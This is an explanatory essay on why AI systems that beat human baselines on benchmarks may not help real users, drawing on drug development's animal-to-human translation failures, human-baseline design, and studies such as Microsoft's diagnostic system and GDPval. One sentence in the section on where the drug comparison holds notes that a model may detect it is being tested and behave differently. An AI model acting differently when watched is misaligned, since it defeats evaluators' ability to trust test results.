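# Why AI systems that beat people in tests may not do so in use, and what failed drug translation teaches about testing them

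## What a better-than-human test result does and does not say

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often report that a system outperforms people in a controlled test. When researchers have then given such systems to real users, they have sometimes found a much smaller benefit, or none. Medicine has had a similar problem for longer. Many treatments that work in animals fail in patients, and only about 5% of those tested in animals are eventually approved. Medical researchers call moving a result from the laboratory to the patient "translation", and they have tried several remedies for its failures. Similarly, an AI test result translates if it holds in deployment, when the system's real users apply it to real tasks with real consequences.

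### Scores and human baselines

Most better-than-human results come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. A simple one might be a thousand exam questions, scored by the percentage answered correctly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, adds that a community of researchers typically chooses the tasks as a shared standard and takes them to represent some wider capability. Developers like benchmarks because they are cheap and quick enough to run repeatedly while a model is in training.

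Researchers get a human score for a benchmark by giving its tasks to a group of people and averaging their results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a usage in which a model is "superhuman" when its accuracy exceeds that average. Models now do this on so many benchmarks that some researchers worry about running out of difficult ones. Such a result shows only that the system had a higher average score than certain people, on certain tasks, under certain conditions. The same system might lose if the people were specialists rather than casual volunteers, or had an afternoon rather than three minutes.

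Sometimes a benchmark has no human figure at all. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) criticise the field for judging AI systems mainly by whether they beat people on separate tasks. Yet *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce language-model benchmarks, found a human baseline in 146 of them and none in 305. A reader who sees a better-than-human claim about a benchmark from one of those 305 papers has reason to ask where the human figure came from.

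People can conclude too much from even a sound comparison. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates the measurement, the evaluation and the claim. In its example, a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The measurement is the score of 75%. The evaluation is an interpretation of that score, such as that the system is proficient at competition algebra. The claim is what someone then asserts or decides on that basis, for instance that the system has human-level mathematical reasoning. That claim may be unsupported even if the score is accurate.

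### From score to benefit

Someone deciding whether to deploy a system mostly wants to know whether it will leave people better off. For that to happen, the system has to give the right answer on the messy inputs of real use as well as on test questions, the user has to understand the answer and act on it, and the action has to improve the outcome.

Imagine a system that advises tenants on whether an eviction notice is valid. It scores 80% on a written test on which housing advisers average 70%, so its result is better than human. In use, three more steps have to go right: the system or adviser has to cope with photographed letters and half-remembered dates, the tenant has to understand the advice and file the right form, and the filing has to change what happens. Suppose each of these steps goes right 80% of the time for the system. Human advisers ask follow-up questions and fill in the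 form with the tenant, so suppose each step goes right 90% of the time for them.

| Of 1,000 tenants, how many are still on course | AI system | Housing advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a test-style question | 800 | 700 |
| Correct answer on the tenant's real papers too | 640 | 630 |
| Tenant understands the answer and acts on it | 512 | 567 |
| Outcome improves | 410 | 510 |

The system succeeds end to end in about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The advisers scored ten points lower than the system on the test, but their end-to-end success rate is ten points higher.

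Multiplying the rates like this assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a tenant whose case goes wrong at one step is no more likely than anyone else to have trouble at another. That is probably false, since a tenant with muddled papers may well struggle with the form too. If the same 200 tenants had trouble at every step, the system would still help the other 800. If no tenant had trouble at more than one step, 800 would have trouble somewhere and the system would help only 200. Four separate results of 80% are therefore compatible with an overall success rate anywhere from 20% to 80%. The assumption is unnecessary if each rate covers only the cases that got through the step before, but measuring the rates that way means following the same cases from beginning to end.

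Radiology has had a formal version of this chain since 1991, when Fryback and Thornbury set out six levels of evidence for imaging technology. The levels run from technical performance and diagnostic accuracy, through changes in the radiologist's diagnosis and the patient's treatment, to the patient's health and the costs and benefits to society. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) applied an adapted version to the 173 radiology AI products they found certified for sale in Europe in March 2023. They found no peer-reviewed evidence for 34% of the products, and nothing beyond technical performance or accuracy for another 35%. The remaining 31% had some evidence from higher levels, though this includes studies that only compared radiologists' readings with and without the software. A later adaptation, the *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment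 Rubric (RADAR)*, has a seventh level for whether the system works in the hospital that wants to use it, because results from other hospitals may not apply there.

Studies of AI in ordinary clinics give some idea of where cases drop out. In *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) found ten evaluations of AI tools that clinicians used with real patients. In two Australian general practices, a system that screens photographs of the eye for glaucoma had no usable image for a third of the 414 participants. A Swedish app distinguished melanoma from harmless lesions very well, but every lesion still went through the usual work-up, so the study could not isolate any effect on care. A program that flagged likely dementia from health records did not raise the rate of new diagnoses when clinics used it alone (10.3% of patients, against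 12.4% without it), but the rate was 15.4% in clinics that also used a patient questionnaire.

Only two of the ten studies were trials that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, one in childhood asthma and one in muscle and joint pain. Neither found a benefit, and on one measure of physical function, patients receiving usual care did better. This evidence is thin. The ten tools differ from one another and are all narrower than current general-purpose models, and Jain and colleagues had some concerns about bias in every randomised trial. We cannot predict from these studies how a 2026 chatbot would perform in the same clinics, but they are a good reason not to infer benefit from accuracy, which is at best a surrogate outcome, a quick measure that stands in for the one that matters.

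### Four kinds of validity

A 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell contains a standard list of four ways a study can fail to support a conclusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts the list to trials that randomly give some people access to AI and withhold it from others.

Internal validity concerns whether the thing a study varied caused the difference it found. Suppose a company randomly gives half its programmers an AI assistant and finds that they work no faster than the rest. If the programmers without the assistant were quietly using a chatbot on their phones, both groups had AI, so we can learn little from the trial about the effect of access.

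External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. Machine learning has trouble with this even before users are involved. New methods often do worse than expected on datasets that closely resemble the benchmark their inventors reported success on, according to *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*. Those datasets nominally pose the same task with different examples, whereas moving a system from a test to a workplace changes much more.

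A test has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues think that a high olympiad score is reasonable evidence that a system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. They think it is weak evidence of human-expert-level reasoning, which also takes common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking. The same score supports one claim better than the other, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid or invalid without naming the claim it is meant to support.

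Statistical conclusion validity is about whether the data support the conclusion, given the sample size and measurement noise. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) points out that most AI rankings rest on a single comparison of averages, in which model A beats model B if its mean error across the benchmark's datasets is lower. Suppose A's error rate is 11 percentage points lower than B's on one of ten datasets and 1 point higher on each of the other nine. A's average error rate is then 0.2 points lower, so A ranks first despite doing worse on nine of the ten datasets. An average human score can mislead in the same way.

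A study can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. For example, a carefully run trial that gives students a simplified task may have excellent internal validity, yet a hospital could learn almost nothing from it.

### How a drug reaches patients

Drug development spreads these questions over a series of studies. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs may go on sale. Preclinical research comes before any test in people. Laboratories use cells and animals to see whether a treatment appears to work, and must also find out whether it could do serious harm. *Step 2*, one of FDA's public pages on the process, notes that these studies are usually not very large but must give detailed information on dosing and toxicity. They may still involve animals but no longer have to. In a rule of 21 September, FDA (2026) replaced "animal tests" in its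 regulations with "nonclinical tests" to make clear that developers may use human cells, organs-on-chips or computer models where appropriate.

The developer then applies to FDA for permission to test the drug in people, submitting the animal data and a plan for the trials. FDA has 30 days to respond. Three phases of human trials follow. The numbers here are the typical ones in FDA's *Step 3*.

Phase 1 lasts several months and involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Researchers look for side effects and for the dose the body can tolerate. About 70% of drugs move on to Phase 2, where researchers give the drug to up to several hundred people who have the disease, for up to two years. They get a first indication of whether it works and learn more about its safety, but these trials are too small to show that patients benefit. About a third of drugs move on to Phase 3. Researchers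 then test properly for benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and only 25 to 30% of drugs pass. A drug can therefore pass animal studies and two rounds of human trials and still be more likely than not to fail.

The FDA long expected two successful Phase 3 trials before approval. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary, who then held senior posts at the agency, announced a new default of one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as an understanding of how the drug works. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), they concede the statistical case for two trials. A useless drug has about a 250 in 10,000 chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of doing so in two. But they argue that a second trial adds little when the biology is well understood, and that two badly designed trials offer false assurance. Practice had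 already moved in this direction. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new approvals most often rested on one study. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reported in December 2026 that the leadership of European regulators had argued in September against making one trial a rigid default.

Testing continues after a drug is approved, because trials in a few thousand people can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. FDA's *Step 5* states that it is impossible to have complete safety information at the time of approval. The agency therefore collects reports of problems from doctors and patients, and searches large databases of health records and insurance claims for warning signs. It can add cautions to a drug's label or take stronger measures. Companies may also run Phase 4 studies, with several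 thousand patients, once the drug is on sale.

Each part of this process has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation. In the table, a harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and budget that researchers use to run a model during a test. The loosest match is probably between patient and user. A patient takes the drug and experiences its effects, while the user of an AI system may be a doctor or caseworker whose decisions affect someone else.

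| Drug study | AI evaluation | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | Test set | A cheap and safe stand-in for the real case |
| Patient | User | The person with whom the product has to work |
| Dose | Harness | How much of the product the study applies, and in what form |
| Control group | Human comparator | The standard that the product has to beat |
| Approval | Release | The decision to allow general use, which FDA makes for a drug and usually the developer makes for an AI system |
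| Monitoring after approval | Monitoring in deployment | The search for harms that earlier tests were too small or too artificial to reveal |

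## What drug development's record shows, and how far it applies to AI

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, estimated that regulators approve only about 5% of the treatments that scientists test in animals. They used 122 systematic reviews comparing animal and human research to list 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Half of the treatments had reached some kind of study in people, 40% had reached a randomised trial, and 5% had won approval, which here means FDA approval or a recommendation in British or Swiss medical guidelines. Approval typically came ten years after the first animal study.

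These percentages cover the 281 treatments whose first animal study was more than ten years old, since newer ones had had little time to progress. For all 367 treatments, they are 45%, 36% and 4%. They also average over very different diseases. Of the 281 treatments, 166 were for diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke, and only 1% of those were approved. The approval rate was 20% for cancer and 15% for muscle and bone disorders, though each of those groups had at most 15 treatments. A different mix of diseases could have doubled the overall approval rate, which would be about 10% without the circulatory group.

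The 5% reported by Ineichen and colleagues is the approval rate for treatments tested in animals, whether or not those tests went well. *The 5% Problem* (Sueur, 2026), a review of the works that have cited their study, wrongly describes it as the approval rate for treatments that succeed in animals. Half of the treatments that Ineichen and colleagues counted were never tested in people. For nearly a third of those that were, the first published animal study came after the first human one, so it cannot have been the reason for testing the treatment in people.

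The rate also depends on what counts as success. In *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026) followed up 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in rats, mice and other small animals. About 20% of the studies had led to a trial in people. Of the 83 drugs with enough clinical data to judge, regulators had approved three (3.6%) as the first of their kind for the injury studied. The rate rises to 8% if we add four products whose approval was less clear-cut, for example because they followed an earlier drug of the same class. It rises to 43% if we also add 29 drugs approved for a different condition.

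The strict count makes sense for judging whether results in injured rats predict what will help injured people. Even so, the 3.6% does not confirm the 5%, because all 83 drugs had already reached human trials and half of the treatments behind the 5% had not. Published estimates of the agreement between animal and human results ranged from 0 to 100% across the 121 publications collected in *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019).

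### The 86% agreement figure and the stroke drugs

Ineichen and colleagues also reported 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people, which seems inconsistent with a 5% approval rate. For each of 62 treatments with at least five animal studies, they compared the share of animal studies that were positive with the share of human studies that were. Pooled across treatments, the human share was 0.86 times the animal share.

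This ratio compares the share of a drug's animal studies that were positive with the share of its human studies that were, so it doesn't give the chance that an animal result holds in people. Suppose 4 of a drug's 10 animal studies and 2 of its 5 human studies are positive. Both shares are 40%, so the ratio is a perfect 1, even though the drug mostly failed in both animals and people. The shares also give a small uncontrolled study the same weight as a large trial. Across the 62 treatments, 79% of animal studies were positive, against 62% of all human studies and 50% of randomised trials. Dividing the share for randomised trials by the share for animal studies gives about 0.64, which is crude but probably closer to what most readers want to know. Even that may be too high, because Ineichen and colleagues relied on each study's authors to say whether its result was positive, and authors can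 judge their own results too favourably.

Sueur argues that selective reporting has inflated the 86%, and that the true rate of translation is probably 5% or lower. The first claim is plausible, but the second confuses two quantities. The 5% is an approval rate, and correcting the 86% for selective reporting would not turn it into one. Unpublished animal failures could still lower the 5%, but they would do so by adding to the count of treatments that scientists had tried.

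A treatment can do well in animals and in small human studies and still be unlikely to win approval. Stroke is the clearest example. Ineichen and colleagues describe a review of 37 treatments for acute ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. The review covered 209 animal studies, 75 early clinical trials and 50 Phase 3 trials.

| Stage | Studies with a positive result | Average effect (1 = no effect, lower = more benefit) |
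|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | 69% | 0.76 |
| Early clinical trials | 32% | 0.87 |
| Phase 3 trials | 6% | 1.00 |

The apparent benefit roughly halved between animal studies and small patient trials, and it disappeared in large trials. The reviewers attributed this to animal studies that lacked randomisation or blinding, outcome measures that differed between stages, and studies that were too small. Similar drops occurred in other fields, including research on a virus that attacks cancer cells, where tumour regression rates were 80 to 100% in animals and 0 to 24% in people.

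Measured treatment effects would shrink somewhat in later studies even if mice were perfect stand-ins for patients. Researchers take forward the treatments with the best early results, which tend to be inflated by luck or bias. A new, stricter study is not inflated in the same way, so its result is weaker on average, and this can happen outside biology too.

### The dispute over why treatments fail

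A drug can fail for reasons unrelated to the animal tests. The company may run out of money, decide that the market is too small, struggle to manufacture the drug, or try it on the wrong patients. Sueur, who wants to phase out most animal testing, accepts this and warns against treating the 5% as a direct measure of how poorly animal tests predict results in people.

Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, tried to separate the causes using published failure rates going back to 1963. (NAMs, or new approach methodologies, are alternatives to animal tests, such as human cells and computer models.) They found that 80 to 91% of drugs entering human trials never reached the market. On average, about 77% of the failures had reasons they call biological: the drug was unsafe, did not work, or did not reach the right concentration in the body. The other reasons were commercial,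 strategic or undisclosed. Companies normally check the biological properties in animals first, so Filipova and colleagues thought the 77% showed the limits of animal testing.

Groenen objected to the study in a letter to the journal. According to the published reply, *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026), Groenen argued that the study confused the point at which drugs fail with the cause. In Groenen's view, drugs often fail to help patients because companies have picked the wrong biological target or don't understand the human disease well enough, and tests on human cells would be limited by the same lack of knowledge. Groenen also saw the steady failure rate as an economic equilibrium, in which companies abandon doubtful drugs early while regulators raise their standards and the remaining diseases get harder to treat. As further evidence, Groenen pointed to AstraZeneca,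 which raised its success rate from 4% to 19% by changing how it chose targets, doses and patients.

Filipova and colleagues replied that they had never called animal models the main cause of failure. They also noted that AstraZeneca had changed many things at once, including its use of human-based models, so its improvement cannot show which change mattered. They seem right that Groenen has not shown bad decisions to be the main cause. But as they now make clear, their 77% figure does not show how many failures animal models cause either. A company may record "lack of efficacy" both for a drug that worked only in mice and for one given to the wrong patients.

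Sueur argues that if sloppy experiments were the main problem, careful animal studies should translate better. Several papers that Sueur reviews found instead that careful studies show smaller effects, which Sueur takes as evidence of a real gap between species. But a smaller effect can be a better prediction. The average stroke treatment scored 0.76 in animals and 1.00 in large trials, so a careful animal study that found 0.95 would have predicted the trial results much better than a careless one that found 0.76. Showing that rigour does not help would require comparing the results of careful and careless animal studies with what later happened in patients.

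Defenders of animal research add that animal testing is only one stage of drug development. Understanding Animal Research, a British organisation that makes the case for animal studies, responded to the 5% figure in *New study finds that "just 5% of animal-tested drugs" make it to market*. It pointed out that drug development already relies mostly on other methods, such as work on proteins and cells, so the failures are partly due to those methods too. Steckler (2019), in *Drug Discovery and Preclinical Drug Development*, would welcome replacements that predict well, but thinks the case for ending animal studies before such replacements exist is mainly philosophical.

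Most people in this argument have a stake in it. Steckler worked for the drug company Janssen, Filipova works for Doctors Against Animal Experiments, and several of Filipova's co-authors work for companies that develop alternatives. Weak study design, differences between species and poor decisions by companies probably all contribute, but neither side has measured how much.

### What a clean safety test is worth

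Animal studies also screen for harm, and here we can work out how much a test result should change someone's mind. Monticello, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*, compared animal and Phase 1 results for 182 drugs from several companies. They reported four percentages:

- **Sensitivity, 48%.** When a drug caused harm in people, animal studies had shown it 48% of the time.
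- **Specificity, 84%.** When a drug caused no harm in people, animal studies had been clean 84% of the time.
- **Positive predictive value, 43%.** When animal studies showed harm, people had it 43% of the time.
- **Negative predictive value, 86%.** When animal studies were clean, people were free of harm 86% of the time.

Monticello and colleagues concluded that a clean animal result strongly predicts a clean result in people. To check this, we need to know how often the drugs harmed people, which we can work out from the four percentages. Animal studies showed harm for 48% of the drugs that harmed people and 16% of those that did not, so harm in animals triples the odds of harm in people. Those odds were 43 to 57, or about 0.75, when animals showed harm, so they must have been about 0.25 before testing, a probability of 20%. Out of 1,000 drugs, we would then expect roughly the following:

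| | Harm in people | No harm in people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal study shows harm | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| Animal study is clean | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Someone who knew only that 20% of drugs cause harm would be 80% confident that a new one would not. A clean animal study should raise that confidence to 672 out of 776, or about 87% (the published 86% differs because of rounding), a gain of about seven percentage points. Monticello and colleagues sorted their data by organ system, so the 20% may describe effects on particular organs rather than whole drugs, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

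Bailey and Balls (2019) made this criticism of the paper in *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests*. They prefer likelihood ratios, which measure how much a result shifts the odds and do not depend on how common harm is. By the figures above, a clean result multiplies the odds of safety by only about 1.6 (84% divided by 52%). In their data on more than 3,200 drugs, a clean animal test would raise confidence that a drug is safe from 70% to 74%. Bailey opposes animal testing and works for Cruelty Free International, but Liu and Fan (2026), who both work for Johnson & Johnson, also used likelihood ratios, as their main measure for 7,565 drugs in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*.

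The figures from Monticello and colleagues do not support Bailey and Balls's stronger conclusion that animal tests are unfit for their purpose. A clean result lowers the estimated chance of harm from 20% to 13%, and a warning raises it to 43%, which is well worth knowing before giving a drug to volunteers. The comparison also leaves out most drugs that looked very dangerous in animals, because companies usually drop them before human trials. We therefore cannot tell from the remaining drugs how many disasters the tests prevented, or how many good drugs they stopped.

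How good a test looks depends on which drugs it is used on. If half the drugs in a class were harmful, a clean result from this test would raise our confidence that a given drug was safe from 50% to only 62%. If 2% were harmful, a clean result would leave us 99% confident, but we would have been 98% confident before the test.

Phase 1 trials are also small and short, so they miss many harms themselves. Filipova and colleagues cite work by van Meer and colleagues in which animal studies had identified only 19% of the serious side effects that emerged after drugs went on sale. Sometimes the animals could not have shown the problem. For example, the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab had a severe side effect caused by a virus that rodents do not carry.

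### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI evaluators have a great advantage over people who test drugs on mice, because they can test the same system that users will get. This removes the gap between species, whatever share of drug failures that gap explains, but other differences between a test and ordinary use remain. A test on good photographs, for instance, would not have shown how often the Australian glaucoma system had no usable image. The advantage also disappears if the developer tests a model with one harness and sells it with another.

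Evaluators can also repeat most AI tests cheaply. A laboratory needs more animals and more months to get another hundred results, whereas a developer can often rerun a benchmark overnight. Repetition reduces the effect of chance, which would help with the many animal studies that are too small, but it can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Scannell and colleagues compare drug discovery to a search for oases in a desert. A screening test points towards an oasis if its scores track how useful a drug is in people, and otherwise probably leads the wrong way. Repeating a misleading test only makes people surer of the wrong direction. A thousand more rodent studies, for example, would not have exposed natalizumab's side effect.

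In other respects AI is harder to test than a drug. A drug is the same molecule ten years after its first animal study, but a developer may replace a model within months. Testing on medicine's timetable would therefore produce strong evidence about a model no longer in use. Users also change. Some learn to ask better questions and catch mistakes, while others stop checking the answers, so a result from the first month of use may understate or overstate performance in the sixth. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem with no close parallel in animal studies.

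Despite these differences, the medical lessons that don't depend on biology still apply to AI. Early results shrink in later tests partly because people select the most promising ones, and AI developers do this whenever they choose which model version or score to publicise. A system's first impressive result is therefore likely to be an overestimate, and buyers have reason to give more weight to a later test that someone else designed.

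The calculation for clean safety results applies unchanged to AI. If a developer says that 99% of the systems that passed its safety test caused no trouble, we need to know what share of systems would have caused trouble without the test, and how often the test detects the ones that do. It would also help to record why a deployment failed in more detail than drug companies have done. "Users did not benefit" could mean that the model gave bad answers, that people ignored good ones, or that the organisation gave the tool to staff who did not need it, and each calls for a different remedy.

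Other parts of drug development's record, including the 5% figure, do not apply to AI. That figure measures how often treatments win approval, which most AI systems do not need. It includes treatments that nobody tried in people, and more than half of the treatments it counts were for a group of diseases with an approval rate of 1%. There is no reason to think that the share of AI systems that help their users would be close to 5%.

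To get a comparable figure for AI, researchers would need to list systems with better-than-human test results before knowing how they fared in use, decide in advance what counts as success, and then find out what happened to all of them, including those that customers quietly dropped. The ten primary-care evaluations that Jain and colleagues found are a start, but they cover only tools that somebody chose to study in a clinic and write up.

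## Checking which people the system beat, and under what conditions

Researchers who compare an AI system with people have a lot of control over the human score. They choose who takes the test, how much time those people get, what they may look up, and how to combine their individual results into one score. Any of these choices can create or remove a better-than-human result.

### How researchers arrive at a human score

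Recruitment matters most when a task needs training, and even a relevant job title is not always enough. A model that "outperforms virologists" on a virology benchmark may do so partly because some of them answered questions outside their specialty. Pay also affects effort, since people on a flat fee per question earn most by answering fast, while a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to check. If only five people took the test, another five might have averaged quite a different score.

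People at work also look things up, ask colleagues and come back to hard problems the next day. Researchers often rule this out to measure what a person knows unaided. The restriction puts people at a greater disadvantage than a language model, which retains much of the reference literature from its training.

The result can depend as much on how the human scores are summarised as on which people are tested. Suppose ten housing advisers take the written test from the earlier example, on which the system scores 80%. Eight of them score 82.5%, and two who have lost interest score 20%. The average is 70%, so the system is ten points "better than human", even though eight of the ten advisers beat it. The system would also lose if it were compared with the best adviser, although the top score in a large group is partly luck. If advisers normally discuss difficult cases, the fairest comparison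 may be with a team.

The system and the people it is compared with also need the same material and the same marking. If the system reads a doctor's written description of a scan while the people get the raw image, the doctor has already done part of the system's work.

Published human baselines often fall short on these points. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) assessed 115 baselines using a checklist they drew from research on measurement. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between people and models.

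*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety evaluations, asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard. Many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the three.

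### Microsoft's diagnostic system

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reported that a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed about 80% of a set of very hard medical cases, four times the average for experienced physicians. The test was built from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks cases for their difficulty and teaching value. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. One language model, which has the full case file, supplies the answers and test results, and another marks the diagnosis.

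| | Physicians | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 21 generalists, each working alone | One model playing a panel of five doctors |
| Cases | The 56 most recent (36 each, on average) | All 304 |
| Correct diagnoses | 19.9% on average, 41% for the best physician | 79.9%, or 85.5% in the most accurate version |
| Average cost of visits and tests per case | About $2,960 | About $2,400, or $7,180 in the most accurate version |

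Two apparent problems with this comparison matter little. The physicians were tested on the 56 recent cases and the system on all 304, but this did not give the system an advantage, because AI systems tended to do better on the 56. OpenAI's o3 was both the model inside the system and the one that marked the diagnoses, which could have biased the marking. But when Microsoft's own physicians re-marked 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with o3 on only five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

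The choice of physicians and the rules they worked under are more serious problems. Seventeen of the 21 were primary care doctors and the other four were hospital generalists. In practice, they would refer many of these patients to a specialist. The physicians also could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. Nori and colleagues had good reason to ban these, because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But the 20% comes from doctors working in a way that few ever do. With unpublished cases, the physicians could have searched freely.

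The physicians also worked alone, while the system simulated a panel. If five doctors each had an independent 20% chance of solving a case, there would be a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one of them would solve it. A real team would do worse, because some cases are too hard for almost any doctor and the group has to recognise the right answer. Still, the result can depend heavily on whether the system is compared with a person or a team. Nori and colleagues raise this question too, saying it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of such cases.

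The study is good evidence that the system beats generalists working alone and from memory on rare and difficult cases. The gap is so large that access to a textbook probably would not have closed it. It is still unknown whether the system would beat a hospital. The test included no healthy patients, so it could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people.

Researchers can let the people in a test keep their usual tools. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), a summary of a Stanford-Harvard review, describes randomised trials in which physicians made better treatment decisions with AI and standard medical resources than with conventional resources alone. The claim that AI helps doctors who already have their references is more modest than "four times as accurate", but more useful to a hospital.

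### OpenAI's GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has a much stronger human comparison group. The study recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. Candidates needed at least four years in the job and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and produce work such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from the AI and the professional, and chose the better one or called a tie.

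In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Scores have risen quickly since. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI did not update the comparison with people in its next major launches. Its July announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives only Elo ratings from a variant of GDPval, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. Elo ratings rank competitors against one another, and the table has no rating for professionals, so a reader cannot tell how far ahead of them a model is. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no GDPval score.

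If some comparisons are ties, a model that does as well as people will score above 50% on "wins or ties", because ties count in its favor. For example, if experts call a tie in 20% of comparisons and split the rest evenly, the model scores 60%. This matters little for the 84.9% score, because experts preferred the professional's work in only 15.1% of comparisons. The model therefore won more often than it lost, unless about 70% of the comparisons were ties.

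The score is a weaker guide to any single piece of work. Two human experts agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate tasks that GPT-5 had lost, the experts judged GPT-5's work better in 23% of the ratings. In another 29% they judged it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% where they judged it catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. A win rate doesn't show how serious a failure was, because it counts a slightly dull report and a dangerous one equally as losses.

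Presentation may also influence the experts. The Decoder pointed out that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the time on plain text but 45 to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so format may not fully explain the gap.

The conditions favour the model because each task comes with full instructions, and the benchmark leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues, using a firm's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down. Experienced professionals probably have their biggest advantage in that kind of work. GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were cut to 42% of their original length, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

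This may partly explain why, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), models reached parity on GDPval while their economic effects remained small. The author gave three of their own work tasks to AI agents and could not use any of the results. This is one person's experience, the tasks were chosen to be difficult, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

An employer is also more likely to choose between a professional working alone and one who checks a model's work, redoing it when necessary, than between a professional and a model. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a task takes a professional 404 minutes and that checking the model's version takes 109. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster than a person, but experts preferred it only 39% of the time. The expected time with GPT-5 was therefore about 4 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or 360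 minutes, a saving of 11%. GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, made the professional slower. With a win rate of 84.9% and the other figures unchanged, the same formula gives about 175 minutes, which is less than half the 404 minutes but far from a 90-fold saving.

### What medicine does about weak comparators

When an effective treatment already exists, doctors want to know whether a new drug improves on it, which a comparison with a placebo doesn't show. Good trials therefore compare the new drug with the best current care and treat both groups alike in every other way. A company could make its drug look better by testing it against half the usual dose of the old one. Similarly, an AI system looks better when it is tested against physicians who can't use their reference works.

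Patients may accept a new treatment that is slightly less effective if it is cheaper or easier to take. Researchers test such a treatment with a non-inferiority trial. They decide beforehand how large a shortfall in effectiveness they would accept, called the margin, and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) describes the design as one for situations where a trial usually cannot aim to show superiority, for instance because giving patients a placebo would be unethical.

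In the earlier example, 51% of tenants with a housing adviser got a better outcome. Suppose that 31% would do so with no help, which makes the advisers' benefit 20 points. A charity wants to use an improved version of the AI system, which is far cheaper, and decides in advance to give up no more than a quarter of that benefit. Its margin is five points. In the trial, 49% of tenants with the system get a better outcome, two points fewer than with an adviser. What the charity can conclude depends on the size of the trial:

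| Tenants in each group | Likely range for the true difference (95% interval) | Conclusion with a five-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.4 points worse to 2.4 better | Not shown to be good enough |
| 3,000 | 4.5 points worse to 0.5 better | Non-inferior |
| 20,000 | 3.0 to 1.0 points worse | Non-inferior, though certainly a little worse |

After the smallest trial, the system might still be six points worse than the advisers. A careless writer would report the result as "no significant difference", and many readers would take this to mean that the two were equally good. The charity also has to set the margin before it sees the data. Otherwise it could look at the first row, choose seven points and claim success.

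The weak point of this method is the choice of margin. In the 1990s, the FDA usually allowed a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points in antibiotic trials when the better drug worked in 70 to 79% of patients. A 1997 European guideline proposed 10 points, so the same trial could pass in the United States and fail in Europe.

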